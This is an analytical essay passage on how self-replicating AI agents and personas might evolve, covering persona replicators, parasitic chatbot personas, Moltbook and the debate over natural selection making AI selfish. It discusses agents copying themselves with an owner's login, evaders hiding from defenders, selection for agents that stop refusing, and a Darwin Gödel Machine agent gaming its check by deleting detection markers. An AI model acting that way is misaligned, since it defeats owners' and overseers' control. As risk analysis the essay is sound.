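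Isolation matters less for agents than for organisms. Isolated animal populations diverge because mutation never stops, whereas agents can copy themselves exactly. The Core War runs and the many rivers of time suggest that even populations that develop separately may not come to behave differently.

Parasites can keep a population diverse by doing the most harm to its most common kinds. Some agents already exploit others in roughly this way. One that Symantec caught ran its work on other people's models. Human defenders may also help maintain diversity if they concentrate on the kind of agent they see most often. Each kind would then limit its own growth more than its competitors' growth, which is the condition for coexistence in the Lotka–Volterra model. A patch that closes a route every kind uses would not have this effect.

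Shared training data is an important reason lineages stay similar, and later training doesn't easily undo its effect. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) took a base model, which had only learned to continue text, and fine-tuned it to follow instructions. Their examples showed it how to phrase a metaphor but included none about time, and the model still favoured one comparison for time. After they added an example in which time is a sandwich, the model still called time a river in 48% of its answers. Changing this habit took five to seven repetitions of an implausible metaphor. They conclude that fine-tuning mostly reveals and strengthens preferences a model already has. A little retraining might therefore separate two lineages less than their owners expect.

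Shared base models also directly limit how much replicators differ. Few organisations can train a large model from scratch, so most replicators would have to start from one of a small number of published models. In Palisade's experiments, Claude and GPT agents all installed the same Qwen model on the machines they captured, so their offspring shared a base model even if their methods of attack differed.

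Lineages can also stay similar by borrowing successful parts from each other. Suppose two lineages acquire $d$ new differences per generation, and borrowing removes a share $b$ of those that exist. The number of differences stops growing at

$$D = \frac{d}{b}.$$

If two lineages gain two new differences per generation and borrowing removes a tenth of all their differences, they never differ in more than 20 ways. One way to borrow is by merging models. Laufer and colleagues found merging much rarer than fine-tuning, but expect that it could eventually join nearly all the family trees on Hugging Face into one network.

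Lineages can lose the ability to borrow from each other, though, because merging usually works only between models whose weights are still similar. If merging failed beyond 15 differences, the two lineages in the example would reach that limit in the fourteenth generation, and after that nothing would stop them from diverging further. Similarly, two animal populations become separate species when they can no longer interbreed. The barrier would be much lower for agents than for animals, because notes, tools and instructions can work with models whose weights have nothing in common.

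## Characters and ideas that spread from model to model

When one agent borrows another's notes, the text spreads to a new agent even though no agent has reproduced. Much of human culture spreads in a similar way, so biologists, psychologists and anthropologists were debating this kind of inheritance long before language models existed.

### Memes and a third replicator

In *The Selfish Gene* (1976), the biologist Richard Dawkins proposed that culture has its own replicators, which he called memes. A meme is a unit of culture, such as a tune, a catchphrase or a way of making pots, that spreads when people copy it from one another. How far a tune spreads depends on whether people remember it and like to hum it, so a meme can spread even if it harms the people who carry it.

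The psychologist Susan Blackmore later argued that computers had made a third replicator possible, after genes and memes. This would be information that machines copy, vary and select without human help. A joke forwarded by email doesn't qualify, even though computers make every copy, because people decide which jokes to forward.

The main objection to memes, from the anthropologist Dan Sperber, is that people reconstruct ideas rather than copy them. Someone who hears a story interprets the words using what she already knows and later builds her own version. Sperber compares this to contagious laughter. A person who catches a laugh doesn't copy its sounds, because she already knew how to laugh and only needed a trigger. In his view, B is a copy of A only if the information that makes them alike came from A.

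If many people rebuild a story in similar ways, its versions will drift towards forms that people find easy. Researchers in Sperber's tradition call these forms attractors. A story may then be common because people keep reinventing it, rather than because it outcompeted other stories.

### How learners change what they pass on

Two cognitive scientists, Thomas Griffiths and Michael Kalish, worked out a mathematical version of this in 2007. They studied iterated learning, in which each learner learns from the output of the learner before. Every learner starts with a prior, which is the probability $P(h)$ it gives to each hypothesis $h$ before it sees any evidence. After seeing data $d$, it updates by Bayes' rule,

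$$P(h \mid d) = \frac{P(d \mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'} P(d \mid h')\,P(h')},$$

picks a hypothesis at random according to these probabilities, and produces data for the next learner. Griffiths and Kalish proved that, under fairly general conditions, the chain eventually forgets where it began. The chance that a late learner holds $h$ is simply the prior, $P(h)$.

Suppose a language forms its plurals either regularly or irregularly, and every learner starts with a 70% prior that they are regular. Each learner hears one word from its predecessor, and the word fits the predecessor's rule 90% of the time. If the first speaker uses irregular plurals, the chance that a learner settles on regular ones is 28% after one step, 65% after five and 70% after ten. Every learner has exactly one successor, so regular plurals don't become more common by leaving more offspring.

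A chain can also exaggerate a bias. Suppose learners initially consider the regular rule 70% likely, hear a word that matches the true rule only 60% of the time, and always choose the more probable rule. Even after hearing an irregular word, they consider the regular rule 61% likely, so every learner chooses it. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) explains that experimenters also use chains to infer learners' biases from the results.

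### Language models playing telephone

Each text in a chain has only one successor, so any consistent change must come from the hosts and not from selection. The psychologist Frederic Bartlett ran such chains with people in the early twentieth century, and Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) ran them with language models in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*. They gave a model a human-written text and told it to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it or continue it. Another instance of the model then did the same with the result, and so on for fifty steps. Six models, three tasks, twenty starting texts and five repeats made 1,800 chains.

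Toxicity, meaning rude or disrespectful language, quickly fell to nearly zero. Other properties depended on the model. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B shortened texts on average, while GPT-4o mini and Mixtral lengthened them. The texts' positivity hardly changed when models only rephrased them, but shifted when models had more freedom. Continuing a text produced the strongest convergence and rephrasing the weakest. Sperber's account would predict this, since a host that has to invent more adds more of its own tendencies.

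To estimate where each chain was heading, Perez and colleagues fitted a straight line,

$$y_{50} = I + s\,y_0,$$

where $y_0$ is a property of the starting text and $y_{50}$ the same property after fifty steps. If the slope $s$ is between −1 and 1, repeating the process leads to an attractor at $I/(1-s)$. They call $1-s$ its strength. With $I = 0.3$ and $s = 0.4$, for example, the attractor is at 0.5, and a text that starts at −0.8 reaches −0.02 after fifty steps and 0.29 after a hundred.

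Every combination of model, task and property had an attractor in this sense, but the test is easy to pass. A chain that scrambled texts beyond recognition would have a slope of zero and so count as having a perfect attractor. The line also gives only one attractor position, even where the texts split into two groups, as they did for positivity in the two Llama models. The collapse in toxicity is better evidence, because texts with very different starting values ended up in the same narrow range.

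The result of a single step can also be a poor predictor of how a chain will end. In the inspiration task, Mistral 7B's texts were less toxic than Llama 3 8B's after one step, but by the ninth step Llama's were much less toxic than Mistral's.

More recent experiments have found convergence in other material, including computer programs. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) had a model repeatedly change a small program that steers an agent around a grid. They ran each chain for 300 steps and accepted every valid change, so better programs had no advantage. In 87% of the chains, more than 93% of the changes led back to a structure that had already appeared, so at most about 20 of the 300 steps reached a new one. Most of the remaining variety came from swapping details, such as left for right. Random mutation showed no comparable convergence.

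This result qualifies the idea that agents will diversify quickly once they can redesign themselves. A language model's changes are much more likely to work than random ones, but it may keep proposing the same few designs. But the model was given only the current program, so an agent with a record of its earlier attempts might propose more varied designs.

Gurkan and colleagues also describe an experiment by Hintze and others in which models turned text into images and back again. The 700 chains converged on just 12 visual motifs.

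Convergence also occurs when each model's output trains the next model. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) measured how much the language of five separate lineages differed, on a scale where 0 means identical. The figure fell from 0.042 to 0.019 in ten generations, as all five moved towards regular word forms and a smaller range of constructions. Filtering the training text for quality slowed this.

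Chains of models can add structure to what they pass on as well as remove it. *Searching for Structure* (2024) gave language models random words for coloured shapes, and the words slowly became more systematic as pairs of models used them to communicate. In one language the paper prints, words for two objects end in "pepi" and words for three objects end in "pitite".

### When selection can outweigh attraction

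These experiments mostly support Sperber, but in all of them the model has to rewrite its input. An agent can also paste a paragraph unchanged, which no human storyteller could do reliably. Pasted text is a replicator even by Sperber's standard, though what a model does with it may still depend mostly on the model.

Attraction doesn't rule out selection either. Suppose a persona is more frugal than its host model would be by default, and $x$ is the difference on some scale. Each generation, rewriting by the host removes a share $k$ of the difference, while selection in favour of frugal agents adds an amount $g$. The difference stops changing at

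$$x = \frac{g}{k}.$$

If selection moves the persona one point away from the host's default each generation and rewriting removes a fifth of the difference, the persona never gets more than 5 points away. If rewriting removes only a fiftieth, it can get 50 points away. An agent that copies its files exactly and rarely rewrites them could therefore evolve much further from its host's default than one that summarises its memory every day.

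A persona left to itself may also become monotonous. In *AutoPersonas*, Mengchen Li (2026) describes "self-locking", in which a model keeps inventing plausible events for a character while the character's life as a whole narrows.

### The argument for persona replicators

*Personality Self-Replicators*, an essay from March 2026, argues that an ordinary agent's persona could spread by itself. Its example is OpenClaw, a free harness that became popular early that year. OpenClaw keeps an agent's personality and values in a text file called SOUL.md, which the agent reads at the start of every session, according to Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*. The argument has six steps:

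1. Everything that distinguishes one OpenClaw agent from another fits into a few small text files, and anyone can download the rest of the software.
2. Agents are already able to copy these files to a rented server and start a second instance there. The essay imagines an agent called BobClaw that does this with its owner's login while she sleeps.
3. The copy doesn't need its own model, because it can use one that a company runs and switch to another if the company cuts it off.
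4. It may be able to cover its costs through free hosting, paid work, donations or scams.
5. The persona mutates whenever an agent edits its files, and most edits leave it working. Versions that spread more become more common.
6. An agent can also work out what would help it spread and change its files on purpose, so design can add to selection.

The essay concludes that persona replicators will probably appear before agents that steal and spread their own weights, and that the harm would resemble that of computer viruses. It recommends that hosting companies, model providers and financial services plan how to detect them.

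Readers of the essay raised practical objections. One who ran an OpenClaw agent for research found it too passive because it kept asking for permission. Another said that agents still struggled with the tests websites use to block bots. A third objection was that the leading models were expensive and belonged to a few companies, which could refuse to serve a suspicious agent. The essay's author largely accepted this last point and put the chance of serious harm in 2026 below 20%, partly because open-weight models were still bad at long tasks. That reason has since become weaker, because an open-weight Qwen model has copied itself across four computers.

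One reader also expected such replicators to make many copies with little money each instead of a few well-funded ones. If a parent with enough money for 500 million tokens gives it all to one child and a swindler empties the child's account, the line ends. If the parent divides the money among a hundred children, each can buy 5 million tokens to get started, and one successful swindle leaves the other 99 alive.

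So far, the argument is a forecast. The essay was a response to Moltbunker, a project that advertised a network where agents could run and replicate without gatekeepers. The author suspected it was a cryptocurrency scam, and a reader who investigated found no working demonstration.

### Moving a persona to another model

The claim that a persona can move freely between models is probably the weakest step. *Persona self-replication experiment* (2026) tested it with a persona from Reddit whose prompt includes the line "You are not made to serve. You are made to become." The researchers first trained a version of GPT-4o to favour this persona even without its prompt. The persona then discussed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 what a successor should preserve. Claude turned the persona's answers into a specification, which the two models used to produce 50 conversations. The researchers then trained an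 ordinary GPT-4o and a Llama model on these conversations.

To see how much of the persona had reached the weights, they removed its prompt and asked each model to rate seven descriptions of its identity from −2 to 2. Ordinary GPT-4o rated the persona's description 1.08 points lower than the average of the other six. The parent rated it 0.88 higher, and the new GPT-4o version 1.38 higher. Llama's preference rose only from 0.25 to 0.42, so little of the persona had reached the unrelated model's weights.

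The researchers also showed the parent 50 pairs of answers and asked which was its own. The parent was right 98% of the time against the new GPT-4o version without a prompt, but only 58% of the time when that version had the persona's prompt. That 58% is close to guessing, though with 50 pairs the true rate could be from about 44% to 71%. The parent also had trouble telling its answers from those of Llama with the prompt, and was right 52% of the time.

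The parent's judgement is limited evidence. It chose its own answer over that of an ordinary GPT-4o given only the prompt just 22% of the time, so it could evidently tell the two apart but mistook the other model for itself. With an earlier wording of the test, it chose Llama's more theatrical answers over its own 74% of the time. If a persona chose its successors this way, each generation might be more of a caricature than the last.

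The results suggest that a page of text is enough to give a model a recognisable character, and that training makes the character persist after the text is removed. But people set up every stage of the experiment, so it tested how faithfully a character can move between models, not whether it would spread by itself.

### Personas that people carried

The best-known case of personas spreading depended on people to spread them. Adele Lopez (2025), in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, searched hundreds or possibly thousands of Reddit accounts by hand and found a pattern that had barely existed before January 2025. Users reported that their chatbot, usually GPT-4o, had "awakened" as a named character. Many then posted long texts that the character had written about consciousness, recursion and spirals, and some accounts eventually posted almost nothing else. New cases surged in April 2025.

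Users helped the characters spread by sharing "seeds", short prompts meant to bring out a similar character in someone else's chat, and "spores", longer files meant to restore a particular character. Lopez tried a few seeds and found that about half worked, even on the newer GPT-5. Users also moved characters to other companies' models, often at the chatbot's suggestion.

Lopez documents all this with screenshots and posts, but her collection can't show how common it was, because she looked for unusual accounts and people who talked to such a character in private left no trace. She calls projects such as spreading seeds a very consistent development, but CivAI's *Parasitic AI* estimates that they occur in about 30% of cases.

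Her interpretation is more contentious. Lopez considers whether the personas are friends with understandable wishes, parasites that spread at their users' expense, or the beginnings of a deliberate takeover. She thinks the most likely explanation is parasitic behaviour that no human or AI planned. Most cases she saw involved no psychosis, but she thought most of the personas did harm by reinforcing false beliefs.

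One commenter objected that "misguided altruism" was a better description, since somebody who believes a sentient being needs help has an ordinary reason to post its messages. The commenter compared Lopez's account to a description of Christianity as a text that infects people, with no mention of what Christians believe. Another reader replied that claims of sentience could help a persona spread whether or not they were true. Both points seem right. The users' beliefs explain why they pass the text on, and a text that produces such beliefs will spread further.

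*Persona Parasitology* argues that the replicator is the underlying pattern of ideas and the persona is only a symptom, so a persona could be sincerely kind even if the pattern that produces it harms people. It also predicts that the harm will depend on how the pattern spreads. A persona in a long private relationship needs a user who stays well enough to return. One that spreads through public posts needs its user only until the posts are online, and one that gets into the training data of future models hardly needs a healthy user at all. If the analogy with parasites is good, distinct strains, each suited to one route, should have appeared by late 2026. If the phenomenon still looked uniform by then, that would be evidence against strong selection, according to the essay.

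Seeds and spores are copies in the ordinary sense, but much of the resemblance between the personas probably came from GPT-4o itself. Lopez notes that users were upset to find that other people had the same supposedly private insights, which she takes as evidence that the themes often arose independently. She also found that GPT-4o was almost the only model that produced such personas without prompting. Both observations fit Sperber's example of laughter, with the seed triggering something the model was already inclined to do.

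The end of the wave supports this reading. According to *Persona self-replication experiment*, OpenAI trained its models not to support awakened personas, sent suspicious conversations to a different model, and finally removed GPT-4o from its chat service. Although the prompts are still available, users who tried to move their companions to other models generally couldn't reproduce them faithfully. The same source warns that suppression worked only because OpenAI controlled the model, chose to act, and had no competitor that hosted the personas.

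### Moltbook

Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened on 28 January 2026, seemed to show ideas spreading among agents without human help, but people may have written some of the posts. Within days its agents had apparently founded a religion called Crustafarianism, written manifestos against humanity and begun to invent a secret language. The security firm Wiz then found that about 17,000 human accounts controlled the site's claimed 1.5 million agents. A flaw also let people post as any agent.

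Ning Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate the agents' activity from their owners'. OpenClaw agents wake up at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, so a person who intervenes should make an agent's posts less regular. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation,

$$\text{CoV} = \frac{\text{standard deviation of the gaps between posts}}{\text{average gap}}.$$

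He classified 15.3% of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts as autonomous (below 0.5) and 54.8% as influenced by people (above 1). The other 29.9% fell in between.

None of the six most famous themes began with a clearly autonomous agent. The first posts about machine consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency came from accounts that posted irregularly. Hostility to humanity began with an agent in the middle group, but Li attributes the theme to people because it became seven times rarer after a shutdown forced owners to reconnect their agents. The phrase "my human" came from Moltbook's own instructions to agents. The origin of the secret language is unclear.

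The percentages are less certain than they look. An agent that posts every four hours with no human involvement, but is offline for a day, could leave gaps of 4, 4, 4 and 28 hours between five posts. Its coefficient of variation would be about 1.04, so the method would classify it as influenced by a person. Li's main check was the 44-hour shutdown, but he writes in one place that agents run by people came back first and in another that the automatic ones did. The evidence from Wiz and the wording of Moltbook's instructions don't depend on this method. Together they show that people were responsible for much of what happened, but they don't show how much.

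Direct copying between agents was common. An earlier analysis that Li cites found that about a third of messages were duplicates of popular templates. Much less seems to have spread through conversation. About 94% of comments replied directly to a post rather than to another comment, and agents returned a comment in only about 1% of cases. Lack of contact wasn't the reason, because nearly all active agents were connected through the network within a day, according to research summarised in *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026).

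Studies disagree about how much the agents influenced each other. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) reports "interaction without influence", in which agents barely changed in response to feedback or to the agents they talked to. *MoltNet* (2026), which followed 148,000 agents for a month, found that they adopted the norms of particular communities, posted more after receiving many upvotes and drifted from their stated personas. Hostile early posts also led to more conflict in the replies. Both findings could be true if models readily imitate the text in their context but keep little of it afterwards. Cultural inheritance would then depend much more on what agents write to their memory files than on what they read.

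Moltbook is a poor example of Blackmore's third replicator because people supplied many of the ideas that spread. Security researchers have come closer by demonstrating prompts that make AI applications pass them on without human help.

### How persona copying differs from weight copying

The table compares three things that can spread between AI systems. The first two are parts of an agent, and the third is an idea that one model expresses and another adopts.

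| | Weights | Persona files | An idea in conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | about 119 gigabytes for Qwen3.5-122B | about 50 kilobytes | often a few sentences |
| Fidelity | exact if software checks the file | exact as text, but behaviour varies with the model | the host usually rebuilds it |
| Main source of variation | fine-tuning and merging | edits to instructions and memory | rewording by each host |
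| Dependence on a host model | none, but it needs suitable chips | complete | complete, though people can also be hosts |

The weights in this example are about 2.4 million times as large as the persona. Editing a text file is also much easier than retraining a model, so personas have more opportunities to vary. The host model's tendencies limit how different they can become, though. Subliminal learning can also carry traits between models, but only through training.

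Dependence on a host also exposes a whole population to the same risk. If 10,000 copies of a persona run on one company's model, a single update can change all of them overnight, and the company can push their growth condition, $R$, below 1 by blocking the persona. Copies of a weight file don't share this point of failure. A persona could avoid it by moving to an open-weight model that it copies along with its files, but it would then face the same hardware and bandwidth limits as any agent that copies weights.

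## Whether people or survival does the selecting

When a company stops serving a persona, it prevents the persona from leaving more copies there, much as a farmer decides which cows will have calves. Such breeding has made cattle easier to manage. Nobody chooses which rats breed, and decades of poisoning have produced rats that tolerate the poison. Since 2023, researchers have argued about whether AI will evolve more like cattle or like rats.

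Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, an American research group, started the argument by claiming that natural selection will probably make AI systems selfish. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied that people breed AI systems and can breed them to be docile. In *Evolvable AI*, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels agree that people still do most of the selecting, but they think this is starting to change.

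### Hendrycks's three premises

The argument of Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, has three premises:

1. Populations of AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection.
2. Competition rewards the variants that spread best and pushes people to give up control over which ones these are.
3. The variants that spread best tend to be selfish.

If all three hold, the most influential AI systems will be selfish. It won't help much if some developers build unselfish ones, because the selfish ones will outcompete them.

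The first premise is easy to satisfy. Hendrycks expects many different agents rather than a single dominant one, since users want agents for different jobs. Successive versions also resemble each other, even without exact copying, because companies reuse their old training data and imitate their rivals. People also adopt some versions more than others. He compares this to web browsers. Users abandoned Microsoft's Internet Explorer, and Microsoft built its next browser on the same technology as Google's Chrome. Browsers evolved in this sense for decades without becoming dangerous, so the first premise alone is not a reason to worry.

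For the second premise, Hendrycks imagines two agents, one instructed "don't break the law" and the other "don't get caught breaking the law". The second agent can do everything the first can and a few things the first can't, so it will sometimes earn more. The company that owns it grows, and rivals copy the agent. Meanwhile, companies drop human checks that cost money and rarely find anything wrong.

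He also points to the history of AI. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed rules that people could inspect. Later programs taught themselves to play, and developers of language models have discovered some of their models' abilities only after release. This history is good evidence that developers will give up transparency for performance, but much weaker evidence that they will end up with selfish systems, since a program can be hard to understand without doing anything to spread itself.

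Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it helps an AI system propagate at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends this. A company is less likely to switch off a system that its whole business depends on, so systems that make themselves indispensable will tend to persist. Similarly, a system that only appears useful may spread just as well as one that is useful.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) stretches the term further, counting an AI system as selfish if it helps people develop more intelligent systems that happen to be harder to understand. That may well reduce human control, but it doesn't produce more copies of the original system, so there is no particular reason to expect natural selection to favour it.

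### Why evolved helpfulness might not extend to people

Evolution has also produced animals that help each other. Vampire bats, for example, share blood with hungry neighbours. Hendrycks goes through the mechanisms usually used to explain this behaviour and argues that none of them would protect people.

One explanation for helping is reciprocity, in which animals help those likely to return the favour. Reciprocity would stop giving AI systems a reason to help people once people had nothing to offer that the systems couldn't get more easily from each other.

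Another is kin selection. According to a rule named after the biologist W. D. Hamilton, selection favours helping a relative if

$$rb > c,$$

where $r$ is how closely the two are related, $b$ is the benefit to the relative and $c$ is the cost to the helper, both measured in offspring. (Hendrycks states the inequality the wrong way round, but this doesn't affect his conclusion.) People and AI systems share no ancestry of this kind, so $r$ is zero. In a mixed population, two exact copies of an agent would have an $r$ of 1 and would gain from helping each other whenever the benefit exceeded the cost. Kin selection could therefore make copies cooperate against everyone else.

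A third explanation is that groups whose members cooperate do better than other groups. Hendrycks replies that groups of only AI systems would outcompete groups that also included people as soon as people stopped adding anything useful.

He is also unwilling to rely on AI systems becoming more moral as they become more intelligent. That would require that moral truths exist, that reason can discover them, that they are good for people, and that AI systems act on them.

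This part of the argument is convincing, but it only covers what happens when nobody intervenes. If people can choose which systems to copy, they can copy the helpful ones rather than wait for selection to favour helpfulness.

Hendrycks thinks selection could work fast, because millions or billions of AI generations could pass in a human lifetime. Each replication in the Palisade study took 30 to 60 minutes. At that rate, roughly 0.7 to 1.4 million generations would pass in 80 years, while a billion would require one every 2.5 seconds.

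### The Price equation

Hendrycks supports his use of evolutionary theory outside biology with an equation that George Price published in 1970. It applies to any population with parents and offspring. Let $z$ be the amount of some trait that an individual has, $w$ its number of offspring, and $\Delta z$ the difference between its offspring's average trait and its own. A bar marks the average over the population. The average trait then changes in one generation by

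$$\Delta\bar z = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w} + \frac{\operatorname{E}(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar w}.$$

The first term measures how strongly the trait is associated with having more offspring, which reflects selection and any luck. The second term measures how offspring differ from their parents, giving more weight to parents with many offspring.

Suppose 10% of a population are evaders, agents that hide from the people looking for them, and that they leave 1.1 offspring for every 1.0 left by the rest. Let $z$ be 1 for evaders and 0 for the others, so that its average is the share of evaders. If offspring are always like their parents, the second term is zero. The average number of offspring is $0.1 \times 1.1 + 0.9 \times 1.0 = 1.01$, and the covariance is $0.1 \times 0.9 \times (1.1 - 1.0) = 0.009$, so

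$$\Delta\bar z = \frac{0.009}{1.01} \approx 0.0089.$$

The share of evaders rises from 10% to 10.9%. Each generation, the ratio of evaders to the rest grows by a factor of 1.1. To reach half the population, it has to grow from one in nine to one in one, which takes

$$\frac{\ln 9}{\ln 1.1} \approx 23$$

generations.

Now suppose that defenders remove 20% of the evaders in each generation before they reproduce. Evaders then leave $1.1 \times 0.8 = 0.88$ offspring on average, so their share falls to 8.9% after one generation and about 0.6% after 23. Removing more than about 9% of them in each generation would make them decline.

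Developers can also change the second term. If they leave the evaders alone but retrain a tenth of their offspring to stop hiding, the second term is about −0.0109. That outweighs the 0.0089 from selection, so evaders become slightly rarer even though they still have the most offspring.

The equation is true of every such population, so it describes change well but predicts it poorly. It gives the same result whether an agent leaves few offspring because its owner dislikes it or because its machine runs out of memory. So neither the equation nor Lewontin's conditions can distinguish selection by people from selection by survival. Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks goes wrong on this point.

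### Domestication

Boudry and Friederich argue in *The Selfish Machine?* that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. He includes selection by people when he shows that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions, but his conclusion that they will become selfish relies on the effects of blind selection. Dogs also meet Lewontin's conditions, but many breeds are meek and obedient because people prevented aggressive dogs from breeding.

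Their test for domestication is who controls reproduction. Animals are domesticated if people decide which of them have offspring, and feral if they have escaped and choose for themselves. Most house cats choose their own mates, so biologists often regard cats as only partly domesticated. By the same test, the companies' AI models are domesticated. People built GPT-5 and decided to release it; GPT-4 didn't produce it by competing with other models and making slightly different copies of itself.

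Domesticated AI can still be dangerous. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI systems to kill. *The Evolution of AI*, an article republished by Open Forum (2026), makes the related point that tame AI would serve humanity "or, at least, whoever owns the machine".

Boudry and Friederich also borrow an idea from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who describes populations by their position in a "Darwinian space". Each dimension is a way in which a population can be more or less like a textbook case of evolution. The table covers several of the dimensions they discuss. Its last column is an inference from the experiments in earlier sections.

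| Dimension | Textbook case | Models developed by companies | Unsupervised copies of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of variation | random mutation and sex | mostly deliberate redesign | edits by agents, retraining |
| Size of changes | mostly small | often large | small or large |
| Inheritance | from one or two parents | from many models, including competitors' | from parents, plus borrowed tools and notes |
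| Copy fidelity | high, with occasional errors | exact unless people change something | exact for checked files |
| Who or what selects | the environment | people | the environment, including defenders |

In most rows, unsupervised copies would be about as far from the textbook case as the companies' models are. They would differ from those models mainly in the last row, which matters most for selfishness. Even when a population has a messy family tree and its members change in large, deliberate steps, the variants that spread best can still become the most common.

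### Whether a market is a good breeder

A company doesn't choose AI models in peace, because it has competitors. Could the market select for selfish models even if nobody wants them?

Boudry and Friederich answer with the examples of aviation and nuclear power, two other risky technologies. Airlines compete for passengers who want safe flights, and flying has become much safer. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures, and the resulting legal costs contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, despite early predictions that competition would erode its standards. So competition can improve safety if customers demand it and regulators enforce it.

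They admit that AI is harder to regulate. A reactor can fail in a fairly small number of known ways, whereas a general-purpose AI system can cause many kinds of harm, and its makers understand it less well. But they point out that breeders knew nothing about genes for most of history and still controlled which animals reproduced. Breeding did produce some nasty surprises, such as new potato varieties that turned out to be poisonous.

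The comparison with aviation is also weak because passengers notice crashes and avoid the airline, while users may never notice that an AI model flatters them or hides its mistakes. Some will even prefer a model because it flatters them. Customers can only select against faults that they see and dislike, so the market probably selects well for reliability and less well for honesty.

An AI system might also learn which traits its breeders want and pretend to have them. Boudry and Friederich reply that only an already selfish system has a reason to pretend, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. This is a fair objection to a purely Darwinian explanation, but it is less reassuring about the outcome. Training could produce unwanted goals without any natural selection, and a system that hid them would survive the breeders' checks. Boudry and Friederich accept that disasters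 of this kind are possible but consider them a separate problem.

### Their concession about going feral

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that natural selection could make AI systems selfish and dangerous if the systems copied themselves without supervision, varied, and competed for computing time and money. An older objection to evolving machines depends on the same condition. *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book* recalls a meeting at which the geneticist Joshua Lederberg and the AI pioneers Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy argued that computers would evolve to succeed humans. The essay objects that this was impossible unless computers could replicate completely without human help and keep getting better at it. The Palisade experiments have made some progress towards replication without human help, but nobody has shown computers continuing to get better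 at it outside a laboratory.

Boudry and Friederich suggest that even feral systems might escape blind selection, because intelligent ones would plan their own evolution. They ask why a superintelligence would submit to such a clumsy process. But selection can act on a lineage whether or not it accepts the process. If a thousand lineages each redesign themselves with great foresight, and ten of them happen to aim to make as many copies of themselves as possible, those ten will tend to become more common. Planning would prevent this only if one lineage controlled the rest or all of them agreed on limits.

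Domesticated traits might not disappear at once. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of how domesticated animals and plants go feral, notes that domestication often leaves them less able to thrive in the wild, though many have done so. A reader of Boudry's later essay said that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them. By analogy, feral AI would start with the habits its developers had trained into it.

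Some of those habits, however, would come under strong selection pressure. At the third step of the Palisade chain, Qwen3.5-122B refused to continue in 327 of 421 runs. All else being equal, a variant that never refused would make about 4.5 times as many copies. If one agent in a thousand never refused and passed that trait on, its descendants would be half the population within five generations. The Qwen agents themselves all had the same weights, so there were no inherited differences in refusal for selection to act on. A single owner could introduce such a difference by fine-tuning a copy to stop refusing.

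### Breeders and ecosystems

*Evolvable AI*, which Müller, Steels and Szathmáry published in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in April 2026, makes nearly the same distinction as Boudry and Friederich. In a breeder scenario, people set the standard of success and control reproduction, while in an ecosystem scenario, AI systems succeed by persisting and spreading, regardless of what anyone wants. According to the abstract, as reproduced by The Living Library, the ecosystem scenario reliably produces cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation, "even in very simple systems". The paper's examples include Tierra, with its parasites and cheats.

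*Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, in The Brighter Side of News, lists several of the paper's many examples of breeding in current AI research. Promptbreeder and EvoPrompt evolve better instructions for language models. AutoML-Zero started with basic mathematical operations and evolved short programs that rediscovered some core ideas of machine learning. In all of these, people choose the test and an outside program does the copying.

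The three researchers think breeding AI is riskier than breeding animals because of the traits that people select. Breeding cows to give more milk doesn't make them better at escaping. But developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, and people can control these systems because people have more of that ability. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a statement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, concludes that selection for intelligence will make AI systems more able and more likely to deceive people and escape.

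It is easier to accept that selection by people would make agents more able to take over computers than that it would make them more likely to do so. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* gives the example of chess programs, which developers have selected for playing strength for decades and which are now far better than any person but no harder to control. Chess programs are a weak test because they can only play chess, whereas the skills that make an agent good at running a company's servers are largely the same ones it would need to take over someone else's.

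Müller and his co-authors also argue that an evolving AI system could be dangerous long before it was as intelligent as a person. The rabies virus has no intelligence, yet it alters the behaviour of mammals in ways that help it spread. *Robot Evolution* makes the same case for physical robots, which could do serious harm with only an animal's intelligence, particularly in large groups.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

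*Evolvable AI* describes some recent systems as edging closer to an ecosystem. Its main example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, Jenny Zhang and colleagues' system of self-modifying coding agents. The system tests new versions on programming problems, archives those that still work, and picks later parents from the archive. Because an agent produces its successor by editing its own code, getting better at coding may also make it better at producing successors.

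In one run of the Darwin Gödel Machine, the best agent's success rate on SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs, rose from 20% to 50%. Boudry considers this only breeding, because people chose SWE-bench and the other benchmark, Polyglot, and an agent's scores largely determine whether it has offspring. None of the agents reproduces in the wild. He quotes a comparison from Anthropic's Claude, in which the Darwin Gödel Machine is to Tierra what a corn breeder is to a dish of bacteria exposed to antibiotics.

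Boudry is right about who does the selecting, but the system is still relevant to the ecosystem scenario because it automates variation. If someone replaced the benchmark with survival on a network, the rest of the system could stay largely the same.

The experiment also shows that researchers can control reproduction throughout and still have a test that rewards something they don't want. Zhang and colleagues gave the system a second task, to stop agents from claiming that they had used tools when they hadn't. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the researchers used to detect false claims.

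### Many users as breeders or as an ecology

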